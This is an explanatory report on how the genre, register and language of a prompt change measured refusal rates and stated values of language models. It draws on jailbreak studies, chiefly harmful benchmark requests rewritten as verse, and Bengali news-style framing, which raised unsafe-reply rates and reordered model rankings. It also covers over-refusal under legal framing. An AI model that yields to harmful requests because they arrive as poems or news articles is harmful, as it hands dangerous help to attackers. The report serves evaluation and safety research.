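# How genre and register affect measurements of language model dispositions

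## What genre and register are, and how they enter a measurement

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Companies and researchers test how these models tend to behave, including whether they refuse dangerous requests, which outcomes they favour and how they describe themselves. These tests, known as evaluations, usually put every question in one kind of writing, most often plain English prose, and the evaluators report the answers as facts about the model. Other experiments keep the content of the question roughly constant and change the kind of writing, to a poem, a newspaper report, a chat message or a different language. The answers often change as well, so it is unclear what the original test measured.

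### Register, genre, language and answer layout

Register is the variety of a language that suits a situation. The linguist Michael Halliday contrasted it with dialect. Matthiessen's *Registerial cartography* quotes him as describing dialect as variety "according to the user" and register as variety "according to use". A doctor may use one dialect all day but change register when she dictates a case note, calms a patient and texts her brother. Linguists in Halliday's tradition describe a situation by its field (the activity and its subject matter), its tenor (who is taking part and how they relate to one another) and its mode (the role language plays, including whether it is spoken or written).

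In *Register, Genre, and Style*, Biber and Conrad tie register to countable features. Conversation is full of "I", "you" and questions because two people are addressing each other. News reports contain few of these because reporters address nobody in particular and seldom have reason to mention their own feelings. Both registers use nouns and pronouns, but in different proportions. Biber and Conrad use "genre" for the conventions that shape a complete text, such as how a letter opens and closes, and a convention may appear only once in the text. They use a third term, "style", for features that reflect the taste of an author or a period. Matthiessen doubts that the three can be separated so neatly, because aesthetic preferences also have functions. This overlap complicates experiments, because changing a text's genre almost always changes its register too. A poem, for example, brings its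 own vocabulary and tone.

According to *Progress and tensions in modelling register as a semantic configuration*, Halliday treated "a register" as a convenient term for continuous variation along many dimensions. An experiment that compares "formal" with "casual" prompts therefore compares two points on a range. Biber and Conrad want any description of a register to rest on a representative sample of texts, so a single newspaper-style prompt is not enough to test the effect of newspaper language.

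In this report, "format" covers register, genre, language and answer layout. Answer layout is the form the reply has to take, such as free text, a number on a scale or a single letter. Each row below starts from a harmless question, "Is it better to keep tomatoes in the refrigerator or on the counter?", and changes mainly one of these four features.

| What changes | The question |
|---|---|
| Register (a message to a friend) | hey quick q, do tomatoes go in the fridge or can i just leave them on the counter?? |
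| Genre (verse) | Six ripe tomatoes came today. / Out on the counter should they stay, / or would you say that it is right / to put them in the fridge tonight? |
| Language (French) | Vaut-il mieux conserver les tomates au réfrigérateur ou sur le plan de travail ? |
| Answer layout (forced choice) | Where is it better to keep tomatoes? (A) In the refrigerator. (B) On the counter. Answer with one letter only. |

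None of these is a perfect copy. The verse adds a number and a time of day, the message implies a friendship, and the forced choice rules out "it depends how ripe they are", which is probably the best answer. A single instruction can also change several things at once. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) points out that telling a model to write a news article or a video script fixes the register, the audience and the grammatical point of view.

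### Base models, post-training and the chat template

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The result is a base model, which only continues text. If it receives a question, it may answer it or add more questions, because lists of questions are also common in documents. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using example replies and feedback on the model's own replies. The model learns most of its habits of answering and declining in this second stage.

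The chat template is the set of markers around each message, one opening the user's turn and another opening the assistant's. People who use a chat application never see these markers, and testers can easily forget that they are part of the format. Most of the model's assistant training used them, so a prompt without them is closer to an ordinary document.

Trhlik and colleagues infer from this history that a model may not express the same values in every writing task. Pre-training text comes from communities with quite different values, and they read earlier research as showing that post-training mostly changes the manner of a response and leaves much of what lies underneath in place. This inference is based on how models are built and needs behavioural evidence to support it.

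### Dispositions and three ways to measure them

Evaluators want to know about a model's dispositions. A glass is fragile even while nothing is striking it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets out the simplest philosophical analysis of such properties, under which an object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C were the case. Models can answer the same request differently on two occasions, so the definition has to allow for degrees. A model's disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under stated conditions, and a single refusal is one observation of that tendency.

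A claim about a model's disposition includes the conditions under which the model shows it. "This model refuses to help burglars" leaves those conditions out, as the word "fragile" does, while "this model refuses nine times in ten when an anonymous user asks in plain English" states them. Philosophers have long worried about conditions that interfere with a disposition, such as thick packing that keeps a glass from breaking when struck. Some say that the glass is still disposed to break and the packing masks this; others say that the packed glass is disposed only to break when struck without the packing. Similarly, a model that refuses a request in prose but grants it in verse can be described as having a disposition to refuse that verse masks, or as being disposed only to refuse when the request is not in verse.

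Refusals are the most heavily studied behaviour of this kind. An evaluator sends the model a set of harmful requests and sorts the replies. The share judged harmful is the unsafe-response rate, which many papers call the attack success rate. Evaluators can sort replies by searching them for listed phrases. *Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of political neutrality in several languages, searched for patterns such as "I can't help" in English and "no puedo ayudar" in Spanish, and people then verified the refusals. Phrase lists are quick to run and easy to inspect, but they miss replies that merely change the subject, and they can flag as a refusal a reply that apologises and then complies.

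The alternative is a model judge, a second language model that reads the reply, usually together with the request and a written rubric, and returns a label. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (Islam, Lia and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to label 18 models' replies to English and Bengali requests as refuse, policy, partial or harmful. The unsafe-response rate is 53.6% if partial and harmful replies both count as unsafe, and 14.7% if only harmful ones do. The judge's agreement with the main human annotator on safe versus unsafe was 0.666 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Two human annotators scored 0.586 with each other, so some of the uncertainty comes from the replies themselves.

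Format also affects judges' verdicts. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) took 100 model replies, half of them harmful, and had another model retell each one as bullet points, as news and as a story. Human annotators who saw only the retold versions gave almost exactly the original labels. The judge that comes with HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, missed 6 of the 50 harmful replies in their original form and 18 when they were retold as stories. A second judge, WildGuard, went from 1 miss to 6, while LLaMA Guard missed no more than before but raised more false alarms. Format can therefore affect a measurement twice, first by changing the model's reply and then, through the style of that reply, by changing the verdict. A judge that overlooks harm in stories makes a model look safer in stories than it is, so this error cannot by itself explain a rise in the unsafe-response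 rate.

Stated values, meaning what a model says it prefers or approves of, come from questionnaires, ratings and forced choices. In a questionnaire the layout itself can produce the score. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, write each rating as a sum:

answer = midpoint + k × (trait − midpoint) + bias + noise

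Here k is +1 for an item such as "I worry about things", where agreement indicates more of the trait, and −1 for a reversed item such as "I keep my cool". The bias is a tendency to answer toward one end of the scale regardless of what the item is about. Suppose a model answers 4 out of 5 to both items. Half the difference between the two answers is zero, so the trait estimate is at the midpoint, 3. The average of the two answers is 4, so the bias is one point. If the questionnaire had only worry items, the model would have scored as anxious. On a 300-item personality inventory, Meyer and colleagues attribute 81 to 90% of the variation between 56 models to this kind of bias, compared with 9 to 16% of the variation between people.

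To avoid a rating scale, the evaluator can use forced choices, asking the model which of two options it prefers. The evaluator repeats each question with the order swapped and builds a ranking from many such pairs. Ratings and forced choices both fail when the model declines to answer. Llama 3.1-8B, for example, refused two items of a values survey in all 30 wordings that *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) tried. Even a biased questionnaire can be very reliable, because reliability is consistency over repeated measurement. The same paper separates reliability from validity, which is whether the instrument measures what its makers say it measures.

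Self-descriptions are what a model says about its own nature, experiences or preferences. Evaluators collect them with agree-or-disagree statements, or as free text that people or a judge code. They are hard to verify, and evaluators usually check them against the model's behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used 240 items built around traits of language models instead of human ones, and still found that self-reports and observed behaviour diverged. It measured behaviour with only 20 prompts, and a larger set might narrow the gap, as the paper acknowledges. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) avoids self-reports. It gives models 2,300 short scenarios, lets them respond freely, and has a judge match each response to one of the possible actions.

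### How an unvaried format becomes a hidden variable

Psychologists met this problem long before language models existed. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes every test as a "trait-method unit" because its scores reflect both the trait it measures and the method it uses. In one of the paper's examples, researchers had assessed schoolchildren by peer ratings and by a word-association test. Courtesy and honesty, two different traits, correlated at 0.74 when both were measured by peer ratings, but the two measures of courtesy correlated with each other at 0.13.

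Nobody can detect this effect with a single method. Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls this limitation "the problem of one". Suppose several raters mark an essay exam that has only one question. The spread in the marks then combines how well each candidate writes in general with how well the question happens to suit each candidate, and nothing in the data can separate the two. The question is a hidden variable, because it influences every mark but the analysis neither varies nor reports it. Adding candidates or raters does not help, nor does repeating the study with a single question each time.

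In the next example, models replace the candidates and formats replace the essay questions. Researchers have sent models harmful requests in both prose and verse, but the numbers that follow are invented. Each model receives 200 harmful requests in each format.

| Unsafe-response rate | Prose | Verse | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% (10 of 200) | 40% (80 of 200) | 22.5% |
| Model B | 10% (20 of 200) | 25% (50 of 200) | 17.5% |

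An evaluator who uses only prose concludes that A is the safer model, since it gives half as many unsafe replies, while one who uses only verse concludes that B is. Sending 2,000 prose requests instead of 200 would make the first evaluator more certain but would not show how the models respond to verse. If verse had added 25 percentage points to both models' rates, giving 30% and 35%, the result would have been a level shift, in which all scores move together and the order stays the same. The table shows a rise in level and also a rank shift, in which the order changes, and this can invalidate a comparison between products.

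Which model is safer then depends on what people will send it. A gives fewer unsafe replies overall if verse makes up less than a quarter of the harmful requests, and B does if verse makes up more. An attacker who can choose the format will choose verse, and against that attacker B is safer, with 25% unsafe replies to A's 40%. The prose-only score is correct for prose, but readers will take it to apply to harmful requests in general.

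Smaller changes than this do reorder real rankings, at least on tests of ability. *Brittlebench* (2026) altered the surface of benchmark questions, for instance by padding them with quotation marks and blank lines, and found that a single alteration changed the order of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) paraphrased the judge's instructions five ways, and one model's rank on a question-answering task ranged from first to fourth out of four. These figures show how fragile a ranking is more than how large the underlying differences are, because both comparisons involved few models and close competitors swap places easily. A design that deliberately varies the context can estimate the size. *EigenBench* (2025) tested five models with each of five instructed personas and attributed 79% of the variance in its value-alignment scores to the persona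 and 21% to the model. Instructing a persona is a much cruder manipulation than changing the register, but an evaluation with only one persona would have attributed all the variation in scores to the models.

### Three readings of a shift

Suppose a model's score changes with the format by more than chance would explain. On the artifact reading, the style has affected the measuring instrument, and the model's tendencies have not changed. Meyer and colleagues take this view of personality scores. If this reading is right, the shift will shrink or vanish once the judge handles every format equally well and the items are balanced, and a different way of measuring the same tendencies will not reproduce it.

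On the concealment reading, the model has a disposition that the usual format masks, as packing masks the fragility of a glass, and that another format reveals. If this reading is right, very different formats should bring out the same tendency, and on closer inspection we should also find traces of it in the model's behavior or internal activity under the usual format.

On the context-dependent reading, all of a model's dispositions are tied to particular contexts, so no format shows its real dispositions better than another. Trhlik and colleagues interpret preferences this way. If this reading is correct, the shifts should be consistent when a measurement is repeated but differ in direction between formats, and a score from one format should predict behaviour in that format better than in any other.

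## Harmful requests in prose and in verse

The invented example of two models that change places between prose and verse has a real counterpart. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) sent 25 models the same harmful requests in prose and in verse. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse, and "single-turn" means one message is enough. The paper presents verse mainly as an attack, but its data also measure how far refusals depend on format.

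### The paired design

The prose requests came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, with 100 prompts in each of 12 categories of harm, such as violent crime, defamation and privacy. The language model deepseek-r1 turned all 1,200 into verse under one fixed instruction. The researchers checked that each poem still belonged to its original category and dropped fewer than 1%. Each model tested then received every text once, with the provider's default settings and no follow-up messages, which produced about 60,000 replies.

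Three model judges (gpt-oss-120b, deepseek-r1 and kimi-k2-thinking) labelled each reply safe or unsafe by majority vote. Five people labelled 600 of the replies as a check. Because both formats cover the same requests, more harmful topics cannot explain a higher rate of unsafe replies in verse.

Bisconti and colleagues also wrote 20 poems by hand, in English and Italian, and 62% of the replies to these were unsafe. They give no prose results for the handwritten set, so the 62% does not measure how much verse increases unsafe replies. They call these poems the "Top 20" in a caption, which suggests that they chose them from a larger number. The evidence that format has an effect comes from the 1,200 pairs.

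### How far the rates rose

Across all 25 models, the rate of unsafe responses rose from 8.08% for harmful requests in prose to 43.07% for those in verse. The rate rose in all 12 categories, with increases ranging from 25 percentage points for sexual content to 45 for privacy, so no single topic accounts for the result.

The differences between providers were much larger. Anthropic's three models went from 2.11% unsafe replies in prose to 5.24% in verse, OpenAI's five from 1.76% to 8.71%, and Deepseek's three from 9.90% to 72.04%. A model that started near zero can look barely affected when the change is given in percentage points. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b rose by 8 points, from 0.82% to 8.94%, but this is an elevenfold increase, the second largest in the study. The ratio is the better measure of how badly the prose score would have predicted the verse score, though the point change is still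 needed to show how many more unsafe replies users would get.

One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, became safer in verse, with its rate of unsafe replies falling from 2.27% in prose (about 27 replies) to 0.60% (about 7). Chance alone would rarely produce a drop of that size. The model did less well on the handwritten poems, giving unsafe replies to two of the 20. Claude Opus 4.1 shows a wider gap, with unsafe replies to 5.45% of the machine-made poems and 35% of the handwritten ones. The comparison is rough because the two sets differ in topic as well as authorship, but a model's score in verse clearly depends a good deal on which poems are used.

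A model may also comply with few harmful requests in verse because it refuses poems in general. Bisconti and colleagues sent no harmless poems, so their data cannot distinguish a model that recognises harm in verse from one that tends to refuse anything unusual. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces a safety index for current models, tests both harmful and harmless requests about the same kinds of harm, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get the top score.

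### A reversal between two models

The models gave more unsafe replies overall to requests in verse than to requests in prose, and their ranking also changed. The table lists six of the 25 models with their ranks, from fewest unsafe replies (1) to most (25).

| Model | Unsafe in prose | Place | Unsafe in verse | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5 | 1.10% | 3 | 6.14% | 5 |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 2.27% | 7 | 0.60% | 1 |
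| qwen3-max | 2.93% | 8 | 55.44% | 14 |
| deepseek-v3.2-exp | 7.52% | 13 | 71.94% | 23 |
| grok-4 | 16.04% | 22 | 34.40% | 9 |
| magistral-medium-2506 | 22.92% | 25 | 77.19% | 25 |

When harmful requests are written in prose, grok-4 gives more than five times as many unsafe replies as qwen3-max, a gap of 13 percentage points. Verse reverses the order, with qwen3-max giving 1.6 times as many as grok-4, a gap of 21 points. With 1,200 requests per format, the margin of error on these gaps is about 2 points in prose and 4 in verse. In an equal mix of the two formats, grok-4 would look slightly safer, with 25.2% unsafe replies against 29.2% for qwen3-max. The two models would have the same rate if verse made up 38% of the harmful requests.

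The models rank in a broadly similar order in prose and in verse. The rank correlation across all 25 is about 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical order, and the seven safest models in prose are also the seven safest in verse. But the prose scores did not predict the gap below those seven in verse. Qwen3-max, in eighth place in prose, was less than one point behind Claude Haiku 4.5, in seventh, and 55 points behind it in verse.

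### What changed besides the genre

The pairing holds the topic constant, but several other things changed along with the genre, including length and vocabulary. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study from the same laboratory, used the same benchmark and rewriting model, and its poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose. A longer prompt might weaken refusals by itself.

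Clarity of intent is harder to check. A poem can stay in the "privacy" category and still ask for something vaguer or milder than the original did. An unsafe reply is a failure of refusal if the poem hides a dangerous request from the model, but answering may be reasonable if the request itself has become milder. The team did not report asking readers whether each poem meant the same thing as the original request, and outsiders cannot check because the team withheld the poems for security reasons. The security specialist Schneier, in *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*, disagreed and called for the release of the data.

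All the poems came from one rewriting model with one instruction, so they represent a single way of writing verse. Bisconti and colleagues say the instruction ruled out strengthening the harmful content. But the instruction that Sorokoletova and colleagues print for their own rewrites makes a harmful answer part of the goal, along with the change of form. If Bisconti and colleagues used similar wording, they compared plain benchmark requests with poems written as attacks. Their result would then apply to attackers who use verse, and less clearly to other people who write in verse.

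A third version of each request, rewritten by the same model as prose of the same length as the poem, would separate some of these causes. The difference between the two rewrites would better estimate the effect of verse. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) uses a related control, searching sets of paraphrases with the same intent for small changes of wording that flip a model from acceptance to refusal. Until evaluators know how often an ordinary paraphrase causes such a flip, they cannot tell how much of the rise is due to verse.

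Bisconti and colleagues also had each model answer each text only once. Giving both formats one try makes their overall rates comparable, because extra attempts easily inflate a rate, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so a method with many tries will beat a method with one even if it is no better. But with a single try, a refusal in prose followed by an unsafe reply in verse may be chance in any particular pair. The rates also don't show what a persistent user would get. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests to an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each with highly random settings, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once.

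None of these confounds can explain why grok-4 and qwen3-max swapped ranks, because both models received the same 2,400 texts. The swap may be due to length or vocabulary rather than verse itself, but a ranking of the two models based only on prose would still be wrong for the verse texts.

### Could the judges have produced the rise?

Replies to poems may look unusual, and a judge may handle them worse than ordinary replies. Chouldechova and colleagues give the arithmetic for this kind of error:

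measured rate = h × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Here h is the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and f is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. Two measured rates may not be comparable even if the judge is equally accurate on both systems. In one of their examples, a judge is 80% accurate on two systems that both have a true rate of 50%. It misses harmful replies more often than it wrongly flags harmless ones on the first system and does the reverse on the second, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%.

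The formula also shows how often the judges would have to be wrong to produce the verse result. Suppose the true rate was 8.08% in both formats and the judges caught every harmful reply. To reach 43.07% in verse, they would have had to flag 38% of the harmless replies to poems as harmful. That rate is high, but judges have done badly on other attacks. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people confirmed only 1,437 of the 6,642 replies that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. Some of those attacks tried a request up to 10,000 times, which gives false alarms many chances to occur, so the figure does not apply to a study with one try per request.

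Judges can also overlook harm, as Eiras and colleagues found with replies retold as stories. Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that model judges tend to inflate unsafe rates, but conclude that their own figures are probably a lower bound because their labelling was conservative. They report "strong agreement" between people and judges but give no number and do not split the agreement by format, which is the comparison that matters here. All three judges were among the 25 models tested, and deepseek-r1 was rewriter, judge and subject. Holding all three roles did not obviously favour or harm it, since its rise of 54 points was the eighth largest.

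The follow-up by Sorokoletova and colleagues provides better evidence on this point, at least for one model. They tested Qwen3-14B, which was not among the original 25, and had people validate all the judges' labels. The unsafe-response rate still rose from 10.44% in prose to 46.92% in verse, so judge error is unlikely to explain most of the rise. It is even less likely to explain the reversal between qwen3-max and grok-4. If the judges flag harmful replies more often than harmless ones, and have the same error rates on both models' replies to poems, their errors can shrink the gap between the models but cannot change their order. The order could change only if the judges' error rates on those replies differed considerably between the two models.

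In a smaller comparison in the same paper, using 20 manually labeled pairs, Qwen3-14B gave unsafe replies to seven requests in verse and six in prose. Twenty pairs are too few to overturn a result from 1,200, but the 30% unsafe rate in prose suggests that these requests differed from the benchmark's. The effect of verse may depend on which requests an evaluator starts with.

### Where the text and the tables disagree

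Several statements in the text of *Adversarial Poetry* do not match its own tables or methods section.

| Statement in the text | Figures elsewhere in the paper |
|---|---|
| Verse multiplies unsafe rates by up to 18 (abstract) or up to 3 (introduction) | 5.3 times overall; at most 9.8 times for a provider and 18.9 times for a model |
| Claude models gave 45–55% unsafe replies to the handwritten poems | 10%, 35% and 45% |
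| 13 models exceeded 70% on the handwritten poems | 12 exceeded 70%, and three more were at exactly 70% |
| People checked 5% of all outputs | 600 of about 60,000, or 1% |
| MLCommons' own jailbreaks raised unsafe rates from about 10% to 20% | From 20.11% to 39.93% |

These slips don't change the central result, because the 25 models' separate rates average to within a few hundredths of a point of the reported totals. They do matter to anyone who quotes the paper from its abstract, where "up to 18 times" describes one of the 25 models.

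The tables also often contradict Bisconti and colleagues' claim that smaller models resist verse better than larger ones from the same provider. They suggest that smaller models may fail to understand figurative requests. The claim fits the GPT-5 family, although its three models gave only two, one and zero unsafe replies to the handwritten poems. On the 1,200 machine-made poems, however, gpt-oss-20b gave 23.26% unsafe replies and the larger gpt-oss-120b gave 8.94%, while qwen3-32b gave 69.05% and the flagship qwen3-max 55.44%.

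### Looking for the part of the poem that matters

Sorokoletova and colleagues used Qwen3-14B to test which features of a poem weaken refusals, which Bisconti and colleagues had not done. They removed poetic devices, such as rhyme, metre or imagery, from poems that had received unsafe replies, and added the same devices to prose requests that the model had refused. They used 30 pairs for each test. On average, a single device changed the outcome about 16% of the time in either direction, so no device was necessary or sufficient.

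Adding rhyme to prose turned seven of 30 refusals into unsafe replies, but the researchers traced all seven to words that had changed along with the rhyme. They conclude that the effect comes from many stylistic irregularities together with altered vocabulary. The samples are small, and some of the 16% may be background noise, because there is no count of how often a trivial edit flips the outcome. Still, the result weakens the idea that models are vulnerable to poetry as such. Text that departs from ordinary prose in other ways could have a similar effect.

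In the second half of the study, the researchers examined the model's attention, which is the weight it gives to each earlier word as it produces the next one. They condensed the attention for each prompt into 72 numbers and trained simple classifiers, called probes, on them. One probe distinguished verse from prose with 98.5% accuracy. Probes trained to predict whether the reply would be safe or unsafe were only about 67% accurate within prose and 66% within verse, compared with about 50% for guessing.

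Sorokoletova and colleagues take this to mean that the model detects the literary form but does not connect it with the detection of harm. The first claim is well supported but unsurprising, because poems are longer and are punctuated differently, and punctuation was the strongest cue for the format probe. The data do not establish the second claim. Every request in the set was harmful, so the safety probes had to predict what the model would do, not whether it had detected the harm. Attention is also only one part of the network, and the researchers suspect that much of the computation behind refusals happens elsewhere.

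### Newer models and other genres

Sorokoletova and colleagues also cite earlier work by their group in which folktales produced slightly higher unsafe-response rates than verse.

For newer models, the closest evidence comes from the same laboratory. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models, most of them released after the first study. It used AILuminate requests rewritten in five other literary and scholarly formats, none of them verse. The original requests drew unsafe replies 3.84% of the time, while the rates for the five formats ranged from about 37% to 65%. On the rewritten requests, Claude Opus 4.6 gave 15.6% unsafe replies, GPT-5.4 gave 30.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 73.2%. These formats differ from plain requests even more than the poems did, because each also gives the model a separate interpretive task. The judges also had instructions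 to mark doubtful cases as unsafe. The figures are therefore a poor guide to the effect of genre alone, but they show that in the spring of 2026, good results on direct requests still did not carry over to rewritten ones.

Both studies tested a few of the same models. Claude Haiku 4.5, the one model that became safer in verse, gave unsafe replies 25.5% of the time in the new formats. For gpt-oss-120b the rate was 55.6%, compared with 8.94% in verse. Models that resisted poems in 2025 therefore did not necessarily resist other unusual formats. No verse results appear to be public for the leading models of late 2026, which are newer than any of these.

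## Refusals across languages and everyday registers

Bengali is a good language for testing whether language and register affect refusals, because its news and chat styles differ in verb forms, forms of address and how much English they mix in. Islam and colleagues built a benchmark, BanglaSafe, to compare the effect of changing a harmful request's register with the effect of changing its language.

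### The same harms in five conditions

BanglaSafe has 879 prompts about 17 kinds of harm, such as acid attacks, fraud on the mobile payment service bKash and the sale of yaba, a methamphetamine pill. A native speaker wrote 309 of the prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 generated the other 570, and native speakers checked them line by line. The team sent each prompt once to 18 models, with randomness turned off, and collected 15,822 replies.

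Claude Opus 4.7 also labelled the replies. A "partial" reply names tactics or sources of supply. A "harmful" one adds details someone could use directly, such as doses, prices or scripts.

| Condition | Partial or harmful | Harmful only |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question in English | 50.4% | 18.7% |
| English, from a researcher at an institution | 53.4% | 20.8% |
| Formal Bengali, in the style of a news report | 63.3% | 13.5% |
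| Casual Bengali, asking a friend for help | 45.8% | 7.7% |
| Official Bengali, from a named organisation | 55.7% | 14.0% |

Translating the direct English questions into formal Bengali would raise the unsafe-response rate by 13 percentage points, while translating them into casual Bengali would lower it by almost 5 points. An evaluator who tested only one version might report the result as the effect of Bengali, but the 17-point gap between the two versions is larger than either change.

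Whether the rate of harmful replies rises or falls from English to Bengali also depends on how harmful a reply must be to count. If only fully harmful replies count, the rate is 5 points lower for formal Bengali than for direct English, and 11 points lower for casual Bengali. Formal Bengali has the highest overall rate because half of all replies to it are partially harmful, compared with 32% for direct English.

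### What the averages hide

Not all models follow the average. Compared with direct English, six of the 18 models gave more unsafe replies in both formal and casual Bengali, and six gave fewer in both. The remaining six gave more in formal Bengali and fewer in casual. Some of these changes are small enough to be chance, since each model received fewer than 200 prompts per condition, but others are much larger.

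| Partial or harmful replies | Direct English | Formal Bengali | Casual Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.5% | 87.9% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.5% | 37.9% | 14.7% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 93.6% | 97.1% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.4% | 42.5% | 25.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash looks much safer than Llama 3.3 70B in English but much less safe in Bengali, so changing the language changes the models' ranking as well as their scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash and another Google model, Gemma 4 26B, account for 63% of the average rise in unsafe replies from direct English to formal Bengali. The other 16 models rise by only 5 points on average. The gap between formal and casual Bengali is far more widespread. Seventeen of the 18 models gave more unsafe replies in the formal version, and the exception, TigerLLM-1B, gave almost none in either.

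### How far people and classifiers agreed on the labels

Two native speakers on the team checked a sample of the generated prompts. They agreed almost perfectly on which register each prompt was in (kappa of 0.915) and agreed 95% of the time on whether it was harmful. They agreed only 52% of the time on whether a native speaker would plausibly have written it, mostly because they disagreed about how much English can appear in authentic Bengali.

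The two human annotators agreed only modestly on whether replies were safe or unsafe, and their agreement fell to a kappa of 0.286 when they had to choose among all four labels. This matters because nearly all the extra unsafe replies in formal Bengali are partial ones, which are hard to distinguish from harmful ones. A second model judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, relabelled every reply and ranked the 18 models in nearly the same order as Claude had, with an overall unsafe-response rate less than 4 points lower.

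Islam and colleagues also ran two safety classifiers, models that screen conversations for harmful content. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard scored 0.667 for agreement with the Claude judge, about the same as the main human annotator. Meta's Llama Guard 4 scored 0.014, which is no better than chance.

Islam and colleagues attribute the low score to a stricter threshold, because Llama Guard 4 flags about as many replies as the judge labels fully harmful. But these may not be the same replies. If a stricter threshold were the only difference, the judge would also have called unsafe every reply that Llama Guard 4 flagged. The two would then agree on about 62% of replies, against 47.5% by chance, and kappa would be roughly 0.27. The actual kappa is much lower, so Llama Guard 4 must also be flagging some replies that the judge did not call unsafe.

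| Share of replies flagged as unsafe | Direct English | Formal Bengali | Casual Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 as judge | 50.4% | 63.3% | 45.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 54.0% | 74.4% | 53.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 18.9% | 22.4% | 20.1% |

Formal Bengali has the highest rate in every row. Casual Bengali is clearly safer than direct English only under the Claude judge. With gpt-oss-safeguard the two are nearly equal, and with Llama Guard 4 casual Bengali is slightly worse. The evidence that formal Bengali raises the rate is therefore stronger than the evidence that casual Bengali lowers it.

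### Style or purpose?

Islam and colleagues' formal and casual prompts differ not only in style but also in who is asking, why they want to know and what kind of text would be a suitable answer. The formal prompts read like the work of a reporter preparing an investigation, while the casual ones read like messages from someone asking a friend for help or facing an emergency. The prompts therefore do not support the description of the 17-point gap as "arising purely from natural variation in writing style".

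In the paper's own examples, the formal and casual versions differ in more than style. In one, Grok 4.3 answers a formal question about how a trafficking ring operates and refers to the user's stated goal of raising awareness. The casual version, addressed to "bro", mentions no such goal, and Grok refuses it. In another, Gemma 4 26B refuses a casual question about a scam but answers the formal version by drafting an investigative article for a named newspaper. Islam and colleagues explain that the task has changed from helping with fraud to writing an article about fraud, so a model that treats the two versions differently is not reacting to style alone.

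One of the researchers read 200 unsafe replies to formal prompts and found that 194 imitated newspaper articles, some with invented bylines. A newspaper investigation usually explains how a crime works, and under the judge's rubric an article that names tactics is at least partial. The request for an article may therefore produce many of the partial replies by itself. It probably does not explain the whole gap, since fully harmful replies are also more common in formal Bengali (13.5%) than in casual Bengali (7.7%).

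The two English conditions suggest that changing the speaker and purpose can greatly affect how often a model responds unsafely. Presenting the user as an institutional researcher raised the average unsafe-response rate by only 3 points, but some models' rates changed much more, in both directions. GPT-4.1 mini's rate rose from 57.8% to 97.0%, while Gemma 3 12B's fell from 89.0% to 44.2%.

Two more versions of each prompt would separate the effect of style from that of purpose. In one, a reporter would use chat language to ask for material, and in the other, a person in trouble would write a formal letter. The likely cause would be formality if the formal letter drew as many unsafe replies as the formal news request, or purpose if the rate dropped to the rate for the casual prompts.

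Like the verse study, BanglaSafe has no harmless prompts, so it cannot show whether models refuse casual messages in general. Formal context sometimes makes models refuse more. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) added a prefix about a supreme court to requests from a benchmark that measures unnecessary refusals. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on sexual topics rose from 9% to 56% in French and from 6% to 59% in German. Gemma 4 E4B and Apertus also refused significantly more in both languages, while Qwen 3 stayed near zero. The same Llama model had a similar result in BanglaSafe, where its rate of unsafe responses in English fell from 12.1% to 4.2% when the user was an institutional researcher.

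### Asking for an act and asking about it

Small changes of grammar can also change what a person is asking for. Compare three sentences:

- Write a methods section that leaves out the failed trials.
- Is it acceptable to leave the failed trials out of a methods section?
- How would a methods section read if it left out the failed trials?

All three concern the same misconduct, but the middle one is a request for a verdict, while the other two are requests for the misleading text itself. In philosophy of language, a "speech act" is what a person does by saying something, such as ordering, asking or promising. Turning an instruction into a question about permission changes the speech act as well as the wording.

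Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, tested how refusals change when a request asks whether misconduct is acceptable instead of asking the model to do it. They started from a benchmark of 270 research scenarios, each with four requests for misconduct, from open to covert, and one legitimate request. Claude Fable 5.1 rewrote selected misconduct requests, changing one feature at a time, and the researchers kept the rewrites that passed a check. For the 32 requests rewritten to ask about acceptability, refusals across eight models rose from 52% to 88%.

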